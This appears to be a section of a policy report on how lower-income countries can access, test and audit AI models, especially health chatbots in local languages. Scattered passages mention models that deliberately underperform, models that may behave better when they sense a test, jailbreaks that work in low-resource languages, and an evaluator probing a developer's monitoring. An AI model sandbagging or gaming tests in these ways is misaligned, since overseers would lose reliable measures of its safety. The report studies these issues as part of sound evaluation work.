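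When a model refuses a request, a black-box tester often can't tell whether it lacks the ability to help or its safeguards stopped it. A developer can settle this by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, or by switching off the filters that screen requests and replies. Testers can then learn how dangerous the model would be if someone defeated its safeguards. A health ministry has little reason to ask for this access, because the tests don't show how patients fare with the ordinary version.

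Testers can have different levels of access to a model's internals. With limited access, a tester sees the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model, asked whether a baby can take an adult dose of a malaria drug, answers "no" nine times in ten and "yes" otherwise. A black-box tester who asked 100 times would estimate the rate of "yes" answers at about 10 per cent, give or take six points, while a tester who sees the probabilities gets the figure from one question. With deeper access, testers examine activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer), retrain the model and look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Charnock and colleagues think such testing gives the most accurate results, but in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model.

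Evaluators who see a company's private documents, or work inside it, can also judge its reasoning and conduct, and find problems that querying a model would not reveal. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on models automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of how staff used the model. METR also lists a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

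An official can work back from the question to the access it needs:

| Question | Least access likely to answer it | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer tested our language? | Documentation, or a letter | The developer |
| How often does the chatbot give harmful advice on malaria? | Black-box | The ministry |
| Why did this patient get that answer? | Logs, instructions and looked-up documents | The local firm, under its contract |
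| Could the model help make a weapon if its safeguards failed? | A version without safeguards | The developer |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Internals | The developer, unless the weights are open |
| Does the developer follow its own safety rules? | Private documents and staff interviews | The developer |

The questions about the chatbot's own replies are the ministry's most urgent ones, and they need no permission from abroad.

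### Who gets in today

Orembo notes that access to unreleased models depends mainly on voluntary agreements between developers and a few safety institutes. The British and American institutes have obtained the most access. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the companies' safety filters, with details of how the filters worked and where they were weak. Kenya takes part in the international network of institutes, but companies decide separately who gets access to their models.

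Access that a company grants voluntarily can also lapse. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. The 2024 blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that METR seemed to have had no special access since then, although many people in the field assumed otherwise. Evaluators also often have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which binds only the developers that sign it, treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. The British institute and Apollo Research, a London evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

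Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, after AI agents at both companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that a METR team had started. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

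OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo and two American organisations, Goodfire and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these assessors may see unfinished models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI trains them, which goes some way beyond what Charnock and colleagues found in January.

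Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a more restrictive arrangement. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment, which seems right on the reported terms.

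Every evaluator the two companies have named comes from the United States or Europe. Anthropic's other evaluators are SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, and it is also talking to Hugging Face. None of the announced work concerns low-resource languages or how foreign ministries and hospitals use the models. A team from Nairobi or Dhaka could apply, but it would probably face restrictions at first. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators that are new to it.

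Most lower-income countries would gain little from having their own staff on the embedded teams in San Francisco. Those teams mainly study whether models might escape human control, and everyone benefits if they do it well. Sending them questions to investigate would be more useful. For example, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, so a group of ministries could reasonably send it their evidence about untested languages.

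### Cyber-capable models for selected partners

Restrictions on who can use a model at all are a separate problem. This became pressing in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and declined to release it publicly. Instead, it gave access to about 50 partners, mostly American companies, through Project Glasswing. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

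Anthropic did not publish the list. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries, and Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* repeats the names. Eight are in Europe, and the others are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India. India is the only lower-middle-income country among them, and none is low-income. India had the advantage of its size, and its government and technology firms had already been talking to American officials about testing the model. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports that Canada's government got access through its national cybersecurity agency.

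New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. NDTV's *India Among 15 Countries Granted Access To Anthropic's Powerful 'Mythos' AI* quotes the company's estimate that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people an attack could affect is a defensible way to ration a dangerous tool, because it protects the most people per partner. But a single attack could take out the hospitals, tax records and welfare payments of a country of two million and still fall far short of that figure.

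Countries outside the scheme get some of the benefit. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos* reports that the model found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. When developers fix such flaws, anyone who installs the update is safer. But a clinic that never updates its computers may be worse off, because attackers can study a fix to learn where older versions are weak. Nobody in the scheme is likely to look for flaws in a payment system that a local firm wrote for one ministry.

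Excluded governments may not have long to prepare. Anthropic expected other companies to release models in Mythos's class within six to 12 months, without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, and an official at Canada's internet registry told BetaKit that Mythos might be more clever marketing than revolution. Either way, the precautions for governments are to install updates, keep backups offline and find someone to look for flaws in systems that only their country uses. A Glasswing partner could look for those flaws for a small country, but the government may not want to show a foreign organisation exactly where its systems are weak.

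OpenAI restricted access differently with GPT-6 Astra in September. According to the company's launch announcement, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. A lower-income government can therefore buy Astra for most purposes, but without the full capabilities its cyber defenders would want.

Admission to such a scheme doesn't guarantee continued access. Less than three weeks after the June expansion, Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that an American export order had shut down some versions of Mythos. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency and one of the newly admitted partners, lost access, while early testers such as Cisco kept the preview. Hale (2026) reports in *'Way out of line'* that Anthropic also withdrew two newer models,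 Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users, and that the order prompted a lawsuit. Ministries in small countries should assume that they could lose access as ENISA did.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Testers don't need anyone's permission to read an open-weight model's probabilities and activations, retrain it, or run the same version again next year to see whether a fault has gone. But inspecting one model won't reveal much about another. If the health chatbot runs on a closed model, studying an open one in the same language may suggest where to look for errors, though the ministry would have to switch to an open model to inspect what its patients use.

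The hardware needed to run a model depends on its size, since the memory required is roughly the number of parameters times the space each one takes up. A model with eight billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs about 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. A model with a trillion parameters, as some leading open-weight models have, needs about 500 gigabytes at the same compression, and so requires a server with eight high-end AI chips. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy but perhaps $20 an hour to rent, so a ministry could test the model over a working week for under $1,000. Compression can change a model's answers slightly, so testers should use the same version that patients use.

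Few African researchers have even that much computing power. An early 2025 essay for Brookings, a Washington think tank, on how far open access could support AI safety work in Africa cites a survey of data scientists on the African platform Zindi. Only 1 per cent had specialised chips on their premises, and 4 per cent paid for them through the cloud. The other 95 per cent relied on ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits. The essay also says an Nvidia A100 chip costs 75 per cent of GDP per head in Kenya and 22 per cent in South Africa. Those figures imply a price of around $1,500, but a new A100 cost several times that, so the true percentages were probably higher. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa also average 87 power cuts a year, a serious problem for a health service that runs its own machines, though hardly one for a week's test on a rented machine.

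Brookings makes the more basic objection that open access leaves African researchers dependent on whoever shares the model, since developers choose what to release and can stop. Sienka Dounia, an AI alignment researcher, described meeting scepticism when he asked for access to models. Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. It cites OpenAI's retreat from openness, but OpenAI released open-weight models again in August 2025. It also cites an American rule on exporting the weights of advanced models, which exempted 18 allies, none of them African, but Washington announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025. The June 2026 order still suggests that the worry behind this example was sound, at least for closed models. Researchers can keep using models they have already downloaded, but such decisions could still cut them off from future ones.

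Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, the leading open-weight model scored about 46 in September 2026, according to its maker, Xiaomi, while the leading closed model scored 58. If Anthropic's estimate that rivals will take six to 12 months to match Mythos is a fair guide, the lag is months rather than years. That is probably acceptable for a health ministry, since accuracy in its own language matters more to patients than a composite score, but a lag of a few months could be serious for cyber defence.

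Nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public, and a fraud gang can get it as cheaply as a university can. Lower-income countries have few incident response teams and would be among the least able to cope with the harm. An evaluator in one of them could reasonably want today's open models for public services and still hope that nobody publishes the weights of a model like Mythos.

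### What a country with a small market can ask for

A government has the most influence just before it signs a contract. For the health chatbot, the ministry could require:

- the developer's test results for the national language and for medical use, or a written statement that none exist;
- permission to test the system and publish the findings;
- notice before the model changes, with the old version available long enough to compare the two;
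- logs that the regulator can read, with protection for patients' privacy;
- a workable way to move the service to another model.

The local firm controls some of this, such as the logs and its own instructions to the model. The rest depends on the developer, and a small firm can't negotiate the developer's standard terms. The firm can still choose a developer whose terms allow testing, and the ministry can give preference to bids from firms that do.

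Governments are more likely to get access or information from a developer if several of them ask for the same thing. A Swahili test result, for example, would be useful in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and the developer would have to produce it only once. Brookings suggests that African countries negotiate for model access as part of multilateral agreements on AI. It also advises researchers to specialise in what developers lack, such as multilingual testing and stress tests based on African conditions, and to offer that expertise in return for access. This is good tactical advice, but developers will pay most attention to languages with many customers, so a joint request should include small languages from the start.

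Testers also need protection. A developer may suspend an account that sends hundreds of questions about overdoses, and a broadly worded computer crime law may expose the tester to prosecution. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. A legislature can create a defence in domestic law for testers who avoid harming users, protect personal data and report serious flaws before publishing them. But it can't oblige a foreign company to keep an account open, so the contract needs a clause requiring this.

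A country can also set conditions on entry to its market. The EU can ask for a lot because developers don't want to lose its customers. If a country of two million demanded access to model internals, the developer would probably leave or turn out never to have had an office there. Such a country would do better to attach modest conditions to particular uses. For instance, it could require that any system advising patients in a public clinic first be tested in the clinic's languages, with the results given to the regulator. This would not restrict general chatbots and would largely avoid conflict with trade rules on source code. Even so, if only one supplier offers a usable service, the regulator may have to choose between an untested system and none.

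### Security and trade secrets

Developers have reasons to be careful about granting access. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who sees a model's word probabilities can sometimes work out its size and architecture, and that a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Reuters reports that companies also fear embedded staff will carry secrets to rivals. Attackers can also target honest evaluators. METR, which had recently raised about $71 million in commitments, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A testing unit of five or six people in a poor country would probably be easier to break into than METR.

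These are good reasons to refuse some requests, but they don't justify withholding the results of tests in the national language, which reveal neither the weights nor the design. Graded access means giving each evaluator only the access needed to answer the question. For more sensitive work, Charnock and colleagues recommend measures that other industries already use: temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. Testers can also study some of a model's internals through an online interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

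Secure sites help less if testers can't get to them. Brookings lists money and strict visa rules among the barriers that keep African researchers out of international safety networks. A developer could set up a reading room in a regional hub such as Nairobi, though it would have to trust the building's security and staff. Some privacy-preserving software lets outsiders test a model without seeing it, but the "secure enclaves" that Charnock and colleagues discuss require all parties to be online at once, which is inconvenient where power cuts are common.

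A trusted intermediary avoids most of these difficulties. The ministry's nurses write the questions and the marking scheme, an evaluator that already has access runs the questions on the restricted model, and the nurses grade the replies. One intermediary could do this for 20 countries, which also addresses the developer's reasonable complaint that it can't host 20 teams. The ministry gets an answer to its question but learns little about how to investigate the next one, unless some of its staff work alongside the intermediary's.

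The ministry also has to trust an intermediary that the developer chose. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Confidentiality terms may stop even an independent intermediary from telling the ministry about a flaw it happens to find. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about what evaluators could not see, and a ministry should want the same terms from anyone who tests on its behalf.

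Deeper access also has limits. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to conclude much from results about settings other than those tested. An evaluator in San Francisco with every internal document would still not know how well the chatbot works with a bad translation on a cheap phone.

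## Testing models in local languages and conditions

The health ministry can find out most of what it urgently needs to know about its chatbot with an ordinary account, a few hundred well-chosen questions and people who speak its patients' languages. The work is less technical than officials tend to expect. The main skills are writing questions that fit the country and grading the replies fairly.

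### How much the language matters

Nine safety institutes and government offices have tested the same two models in ten languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Kenya was the only lower-income country to take part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes started with 699 English prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. They translated some or all of these into nine other languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, and native speakers checked the translations. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts, and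 human graders marked each reply acceptable or unacceptable.

Averaged over the languages, one model gave acceptable replies 85 per cent of the time and the other 74 per cent. Most languages scored slightly below English, and none fell more than about 10 to 15 points below it. But when testers tried to trick the models, at least one of the two gave acceptable replies only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 points on the same type of harm, so a ministry's choice of model could matter more than the language it uses. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

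These figures are rough. With 699 prompts, a gap of less than four points between two languages could easily be due to chance, and the institutes ran the test only once in each language. Both models are also now old.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. Grok 3, a language model, generated the prompts in English, two harmless and two harmful for each local scenario. Software translated the prompts, and native speakers checked them. The test used about 1,000 prompts per language and compared the replies with those to the English originals. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded 2,500 replies from each model. The table gives its average marks out of 100, which are not failure rates.

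| Model | Handling of risk: African languages | Handling of risk: English | Quality of language: African languages | Quality of language: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 | 99 | 86 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 88 | 69 | 93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69 | 88 | 47 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 76 | 8 | 74 |

The best commercial model had almost closed the safety gap, while the lowest-scoring model, a small open-weight one, had a gap of 44 points. This should worry a ministry that wants such a model because it is cheap and keeps patients' messages in the country. The top score may be a little too high, because the grader came from the same OpenAI family as GPT-5.6 Luna. The safety institutes had chosen a grader from a different family to avoid that bias.

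A local firm might try to make up for a weak model by adding a safety filter, a second model that screens conversations for violations. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as filters on 2,307 conversations in ten African languages. Each model had to decide whether a chatbot's replies broke a set of written rules. The paper scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of violations a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best, DeepSeek-3.1, scored 98 when the rules and conversations were in English and 81 when both were in an African language. NeMoGuard, a specialised filter, fell from 37 to 1 between the same conditions.

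Six of the seven general-purpose models did better when the rules stayed in English and only the conversation was in the African language. A firm can do the same at no cost. The advantage may partly reflect poor translation of the rules, which scored much lower for quality than the translated conversations.

### When poor language passes for safety

A model that barely speaks a language can appear safe when tested in it. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 500 harmful requests in Hausa and recorded a refusal rate of 100 per cent. But 96 per cent of the responses counted as refusals were in very poor Hausa, and many did not engage with the request. On 200 harmless questions, the model earned only 26 per cent of the available marks for helpfulness.

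Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, found what looks like the opposite. They gave six older models 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Refusal rates reached 69 per cent in English but fell as low as zero in Yoruba, because the models had not understood the prompts. The two studies used different models, but their scoring methods probably explain much of the contrast. The Hausa study graded each reply as safe or unsafe, so nonsense counted as safe, whereas the Yoruba study did not count nonsense as a refusal.

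A ministry couldn't learn what it needs to know from a result of either 100 per cent or zero. Anyanwu and her colleagues had native speakers mark every reply separately on whether the model understood the prompt, whether the reply was harmful and whether it was helpful. The health ministry could do the same. It should also mix harmless questions with dangerous ones, because a chatbot that refuses to explain a lethal dose is safe only in a very limited sense if it can't explain the correct dose either.

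A developer's list of supported languages is weak evidence that a model understands them. Aya 101 was trained on 101 languages, including African ones, yet it understood only 28 per cent of the Yoruba test prompts. A model that seems safe only because it doesn't understand a language may no longer seem safe once a new version learns it, so testers should repeat the whole test after every upgrade, even one that plainly improves the chatbot.

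Local retraining doesn't easily solve the problem. Lemofouet and colleagues produced no version of the Hausa model that was safe, helpful and fluent at once. Training it on 10,000 examples of good replies made its refusals more fluent, but raised the share of harmless questions it refused from 10 to 25 per cent. A further round of training lowered that share to 11 per cent but ruined the Hausa again.

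### Building a test set: how BBQ became Indian

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is an American test of whether language models rely on stereotypes. In one item, a driver gives a grandfather and his grandson a lift home after seeing them walk slowly past a shop. The model must answer "Who was struggling to walk home?" with the grandfather, the grandson or "unknown". With only this information, the correct answer is "unknown". A longer version adds that the grandson was struggling while his grandfather walked ahead with the groceries. A model that still picks the grandfather has relied on the stereotype instead of the text.

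Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *BharatBBQ*, adapted this test to India. Their procedure would suit most countries:

1. They asked people across India which stereotypes they had come across and received 241 anonymous responses. They kept a stereotype only if at least three people mentioned it, added others from published studies, and looked for news or research to confirm each one. This left 307.
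2. They checked every BBQ template (a scenario with blanks for the people in it) against that list. They dropped 16, such as one about greedy Jews, a stereotype with little currency in India. They changed 20, for instance by replacing an American shop with an Indian one, and kept 164 as they were.
3. They wrote 139 new templates, 25 of them about caste. Some name the caste outright. Others use surnames that signal it, such as Agarwal and Goyal for the Baniya, a trading caste.
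4. Two people who knew Indian society checked each new template independently. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect.
5. Filling in the blanks produced 49,108 examples in English. Translation software put them into Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Telugu, Tamil, Odia and Assamese.
6. The software then translated everything back into English, and a program measured how far the meaning had drifted. A speaker of each language checked and corrected the examples that had drifted too far. Two more speakers rated a sample of 200 of the others, and average ratings came to at least 4.4 out of 5.

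Using names is a good idea, because an official reading a real welfare application sees a surname, not a caste label. The checks are less thorough than the size of the test suggests. Humans read only a small sample of the translations that passed, and all 49,108 examples come from 323 templates, so a fault in one template spreads to many examples. One template mentions speakers from Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh, and the question is who is "more likely" to have given a speech in Hindi. Hindi is the main language of Uttar Pradesh but not of Tamil Nadu, so "unknown" is not the only sensible answer.

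Tomar and colleagues also added a new metric. The older bias score counts how often a model picks the stereotyped group, subtracts how often it picks the other group, and divides by the number of questions. BharatBBQ asks each question in two forms, one about who fits the stereotype ("Who was struggling?") and one about who defies it ("Who was walking easily?"). A thoroughly prejudiced model picks the grandfather for the first and the grandson for the second, so its answers cancel out and it scores zero. The new stereotypical bias score instead gives the share of answers that agree with the stereotype. For questions whose correct answer is "unknown", the two scores work out like this:

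| What the model does | Bias score | Stereotypical bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "unknown" | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the stereotype every time | 0 | 1 |
| Names the stereotyped group every time | 1 | 0.5 |
| Picks one of the three answers at random | About 0 | About 0.33 |

The new score identifies the prejudiced model that the old one misses. However, a model that guesses because it can't understand the text scores about 0.33, so a middling score in a low-resource language may reflect poor comprehension rather than prejudice. Testers should report accuracy alongside the score, particularly for the longer versions, which contain the answer.

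On those longer versions, all five models that Tomar and colleagues tested were most accurate in English. Bias scores were higher in Indian languages in nearly every comparison. Gemma's bias score on questions with no clear answer rose from 0.025 in English to 0.15 in Bengali. Local content also affected bias scores even when the test was in English. Gemma's stereotypical bias score for age was 0.25 on the American test and 0.47 on the Indian one.

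For the health chatbot, the same steps would start with clinical mistakes. Nurses in several districts would list dangerous misunderstandings they have seen, and the ministry would keep those that at least three nurses reported and a clinical guideline confirms. Writers would turn each into a few questions in patients' own words. Red-teaming events can supply more examples. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report* mentions one that a Singaporean government agency and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held in late 2024 for Asia-Pacific languages and cultures.

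### Why translating an English test is not enough

Good English tests are free, and software can translate a thousand prompts in minutes. Translated tests work tolerably for questions that mean the same everywhere, such as whether a toddler can take an adult dose of paracetamol, but they fail in several ways for other questions.

Machine translation can change what a prompt asks. Lemofouet and colleagues found that translating prompts into Hausa this way softened harmful wording, which makes the test easier than the English original and makes the model look safer than it is. In the joint exercise, translation software kept mixing Mandarin into Cantonese. English names left in translated prompts also mixed languages in a way few real users would.

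A correctly translated test prompt can still reflect laws or customs that don't apply locally. A Canadian team graded the Cantonese replies by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was based on the premise that copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* breached copyright, but the copyright had expired in Canada, so a helpful answer was acceptable there. Vij and colleagues advise testers to rewrite prompts for each culture, though they admit that rewritten prompts are harder to compare between languages. That drawback matters little to a ministry that only wants to know whether its own chatbot is safe.

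Tests also tend to exclude the languages with the least data. Abdullahi and colleagues translated their conversations and rules by machine and discarded every pair that scored below 70 out of 100 for quality. That cut the Igbo test from 388 conversations to 98 and the Nyanja test from 144 to 39. With 39 conversations, a measured error rate of 44 per cent has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and its neighbours, scored almost zero and was excluded entirely. A language model gave the quality scores and no Tumbuka speaker checked them, so the translations may have been useless, or the scoring model may have been unable to judge Tumbuka.

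Adaptation can also go too far. Lemofouet and colleagues removed prompts about privacy because they judged the topic irrelevant to Hausa speakers. A Hausa speaker who texts a chatbot about a pregnancy she is hiding from her family would surely disagree. Before dropping a topic, testers should consult some of the people who will use the system.

### Free tools for running the tests

Testers need software to send the prompts, store the replies and add up the scores. Two free, open-source packages cover most needs. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation publishes Project Moonshot. The institutes used Moonshot for the joint exercise.

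| Tool | Skills needed | Hardware | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Someone who writes Python | A laptop for models reached online; far more for a large model run locally | Whatever the testers supply |
| Project Moonshot | Someone to install it; others can then work through web pages | The same | Whatever the testers supply, plus the joint exercise's translated prompts |
| A spreadsheet | Ordinary office skills | Any computer | Whatever the testers supply |

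A team with one programmer should probably choose Inspect, which is more flexible and can also test AI agents that carry out tasks. Moonshot suits a ministry whose testers are mostly nurses or lawyers. A spreadsheet is adequate for a first test of 50 questions, but someone has to paste in every question and reply and record the date and model version.

Neither package contains any Kinyarwanda or Tigrinya, so the ministry still has to find or write the questions. Ready-made local question sets are starting to appear. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) describes an open framework for Indian languages with a bias module called BharatBBQ. Compared with the original BharatBBQ, the module's list of categories adds tribal community and urban–rural identity and omits sexual orientation. Anyone comparing scores should check that they came from the same questions.

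Azime and colleagues also offer small models that each do one job in African languages. One, with 270 million parameters, sorts prompts into safe and unsafe about as well as some models 30 times its size, and should run on an ordinary laptop. Another detects refusals and had an F1 score above 90, compared with under 70 for an existing detector not trained on African languages. Both were tested on new prompts from the same collection as their training data, so they would probably do somewhat worse on messages from a health ministry's patients.

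### Using one model to grade another

Grading replies by hand is slow, so many testers have a second model, called the judge, grade them using instructions on what counts as acceptable. This costs little and is often reasonable in English. In a low-resource language, the judge may have the same weakness as the model it is grading. If so, it will give confident marks to replies it has misread.

In the joint exercise, the judge and the humans disagreed on 19 per cent of replies in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 11 per cent in Mandarin. Kiswahili was among the four languages where they disagreed on no more than 5 per cent, so how well-resourced a language is doesn't reliably predict how well a judge will do. They disagreed most often because the judge had accepted a reply that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

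Even these figures overstate how well the judge performs. If 85 per cent of a model's replies are acceptable, a judge that approved every reply would disagree with the humans only 15 per cent of the time. The more important measure is the share of harmful replies the judge catches. Suppose it catches all of them in English but only half in the national language. If a chatbot fails 5 per cent of the time in English and 10 per cent in the national language, the judge would flag 5 per cent of replies in both, and the ministry would wrongly conclude that the chatbot was equally safe in both languages.

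Some judges also refuse to grade harmful material. Azime and colleagues found that several candidates blocked it because the harmful prompts triggered their own safeguards.

A ministry can still save time with a judge model if people check its work in every language. Graders should mark a random sample of the replies, including ones the judge accepted, and work out what share of harmful replies it missed. If it missed more than a few, people should grade everything. Human graders make mistakes too. In the joint exercise, some changed their minds when they saw the same reply again, and most languages had few graders to check one another's work. For these reasons, the example below pays for two graders.

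### How many prompts, and what they cost

Suppose the ministry wants to compare the chatbot in five languages and to notice if it fails 10 per cent of the time in one and 5 per cent in another. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where there is none (the significance level), and wants an 80 per cent chance of seeing a real one (the power). These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of prompts per language:

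n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 432

With only 100 prompts per language, the test would notice the difference about one time in four.

Testing a model on 432 prompts in each of five languages produces 2,160 replies. If two graders assess each reply, they make 4,320 judgements in total. At three minutes per judgement, grading takes 216 hours, or a little under three days' work for each of ten graders.

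Access to the model costs much less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, gives the November 2025 price of that Anthropic model as $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million of output. Low-resource languages often use more tokens per word than English, so a generous allowance is 500 tokens for each question and 1,500 for each reply. That comes to about $5 for the questions and $81 for the replies. In this table, the $10 hourly wage, the ten minutes per prompt and the rate of disagreement are all invented:

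| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking the prompts, ten minutes each | 360 hours | $3,600 |
| Two graders for every reply | 216 hours | $2,160 |
| A third grader where the two disagree, one reply in ten | 10.8 hours | $108 |
| Access to the model | 4.3 million tokens | $86 |
| Total | | $5,954 |

Harder tasks would change the balance. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports average costs of $2.03 per task for Opus 5 and $1.53 for Sonnet 5 on a 2026 set of demanding benchmarks. At those rates, 2,160 tasks would cost about $4,400 with Opus 5 or $3,300 with Sonnet 5. Testing a chatbot's short replies should cost far less, but testing an AI agent could easily cost more.

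The prompts are the largest expense and the only one the ministry won't have to pay in full again next year, provided it keeps them private. The second round would cost about $2,400 plus the cost of any new prompts.

The number of prompts needed, 432 here, depends on the question. The ministry would need about 185 to check one language against a fixed limit of 5 per cent. To compare four languages with a fifth, it would need about 610 per language, because making four comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm and the ministry has to tighten the significance level to allow for this.

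The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. AfriGuard's 1,000 prompts per language come from about 250 scenarios, with four prompts each. If a model misunderstands a scenario, it may fail all four prompts, so testers learn less from these 1,000 prompts than they would from 1,000 unrelated ones. Rewording 50 questions to reach 432 would save most of the writing time, but much of the grading would add little information.

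### What a good score leaves open

A test measures how often a model fails on the test's own questions. If half of those questions are dangerous requests, a 5 per cent failure rate doesn't mean that 5 per cent of patients will get a harmful reply, since most patients ask about coughs and clinic hours. To estimate the share of patients who will, the ministry would have to test the model on a random sample of real messages, with the patients' privacy protected.

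A model's reply does not by itself determine whether a patient is harmed. One mother may ignore bad advice because her neighbour is a nurse, while another may follow good advice to go to a clinic that has no medicine. Abdullahi and colleagues warn that benchmark results are not definitive measures of safety in use. Finding out what happened to patients requires an audit of the deployed system, using complaints, clinic records and visits.

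Most of these tests also use single, neatly written questions, whereas patients misspell words, switch languages mid-sentence and ask follow-up questions. Anyanwu and colleagues, who also used single prompts, cite evidence that models become less safe as a conversation goes on, especially in languages other than English. The ministry could turn 50 of its prompts into conversations of five or six messages, which take longer to grade but are closer to what patients do.

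A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. If models behave better when a prompt looks like a test, formal scores will be too high. An outsider with only black-box access can't rule this out. The ministry can look for signs of it by sending some test questions in patients' own wording from ordinary phones over several weeks and comparing the results with the formal test. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the formal score, though the change in wording alone might explain it.

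## Auditing AI systems already in public use

An audit of an AI system in use can show whom it has affected, what officials did with its output and whether anyone could get a mistake corrected. Governments in the Global South use hundreds of these systems, but outsiders have audited very few.

### How many audits there have been

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Ten to fifteen of these meet the strictest definition. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms.

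The count covers second-party and third-party work on specific systems in use or close to it. It excludes journalism, advocacy, policy mapping and reports on a country's general readiness for AI. The paper, a working draft from July 2026, describes no systematic search for cases, so its list could easily be missing a report in Indonesian or French, or one that a ministry did not publish.

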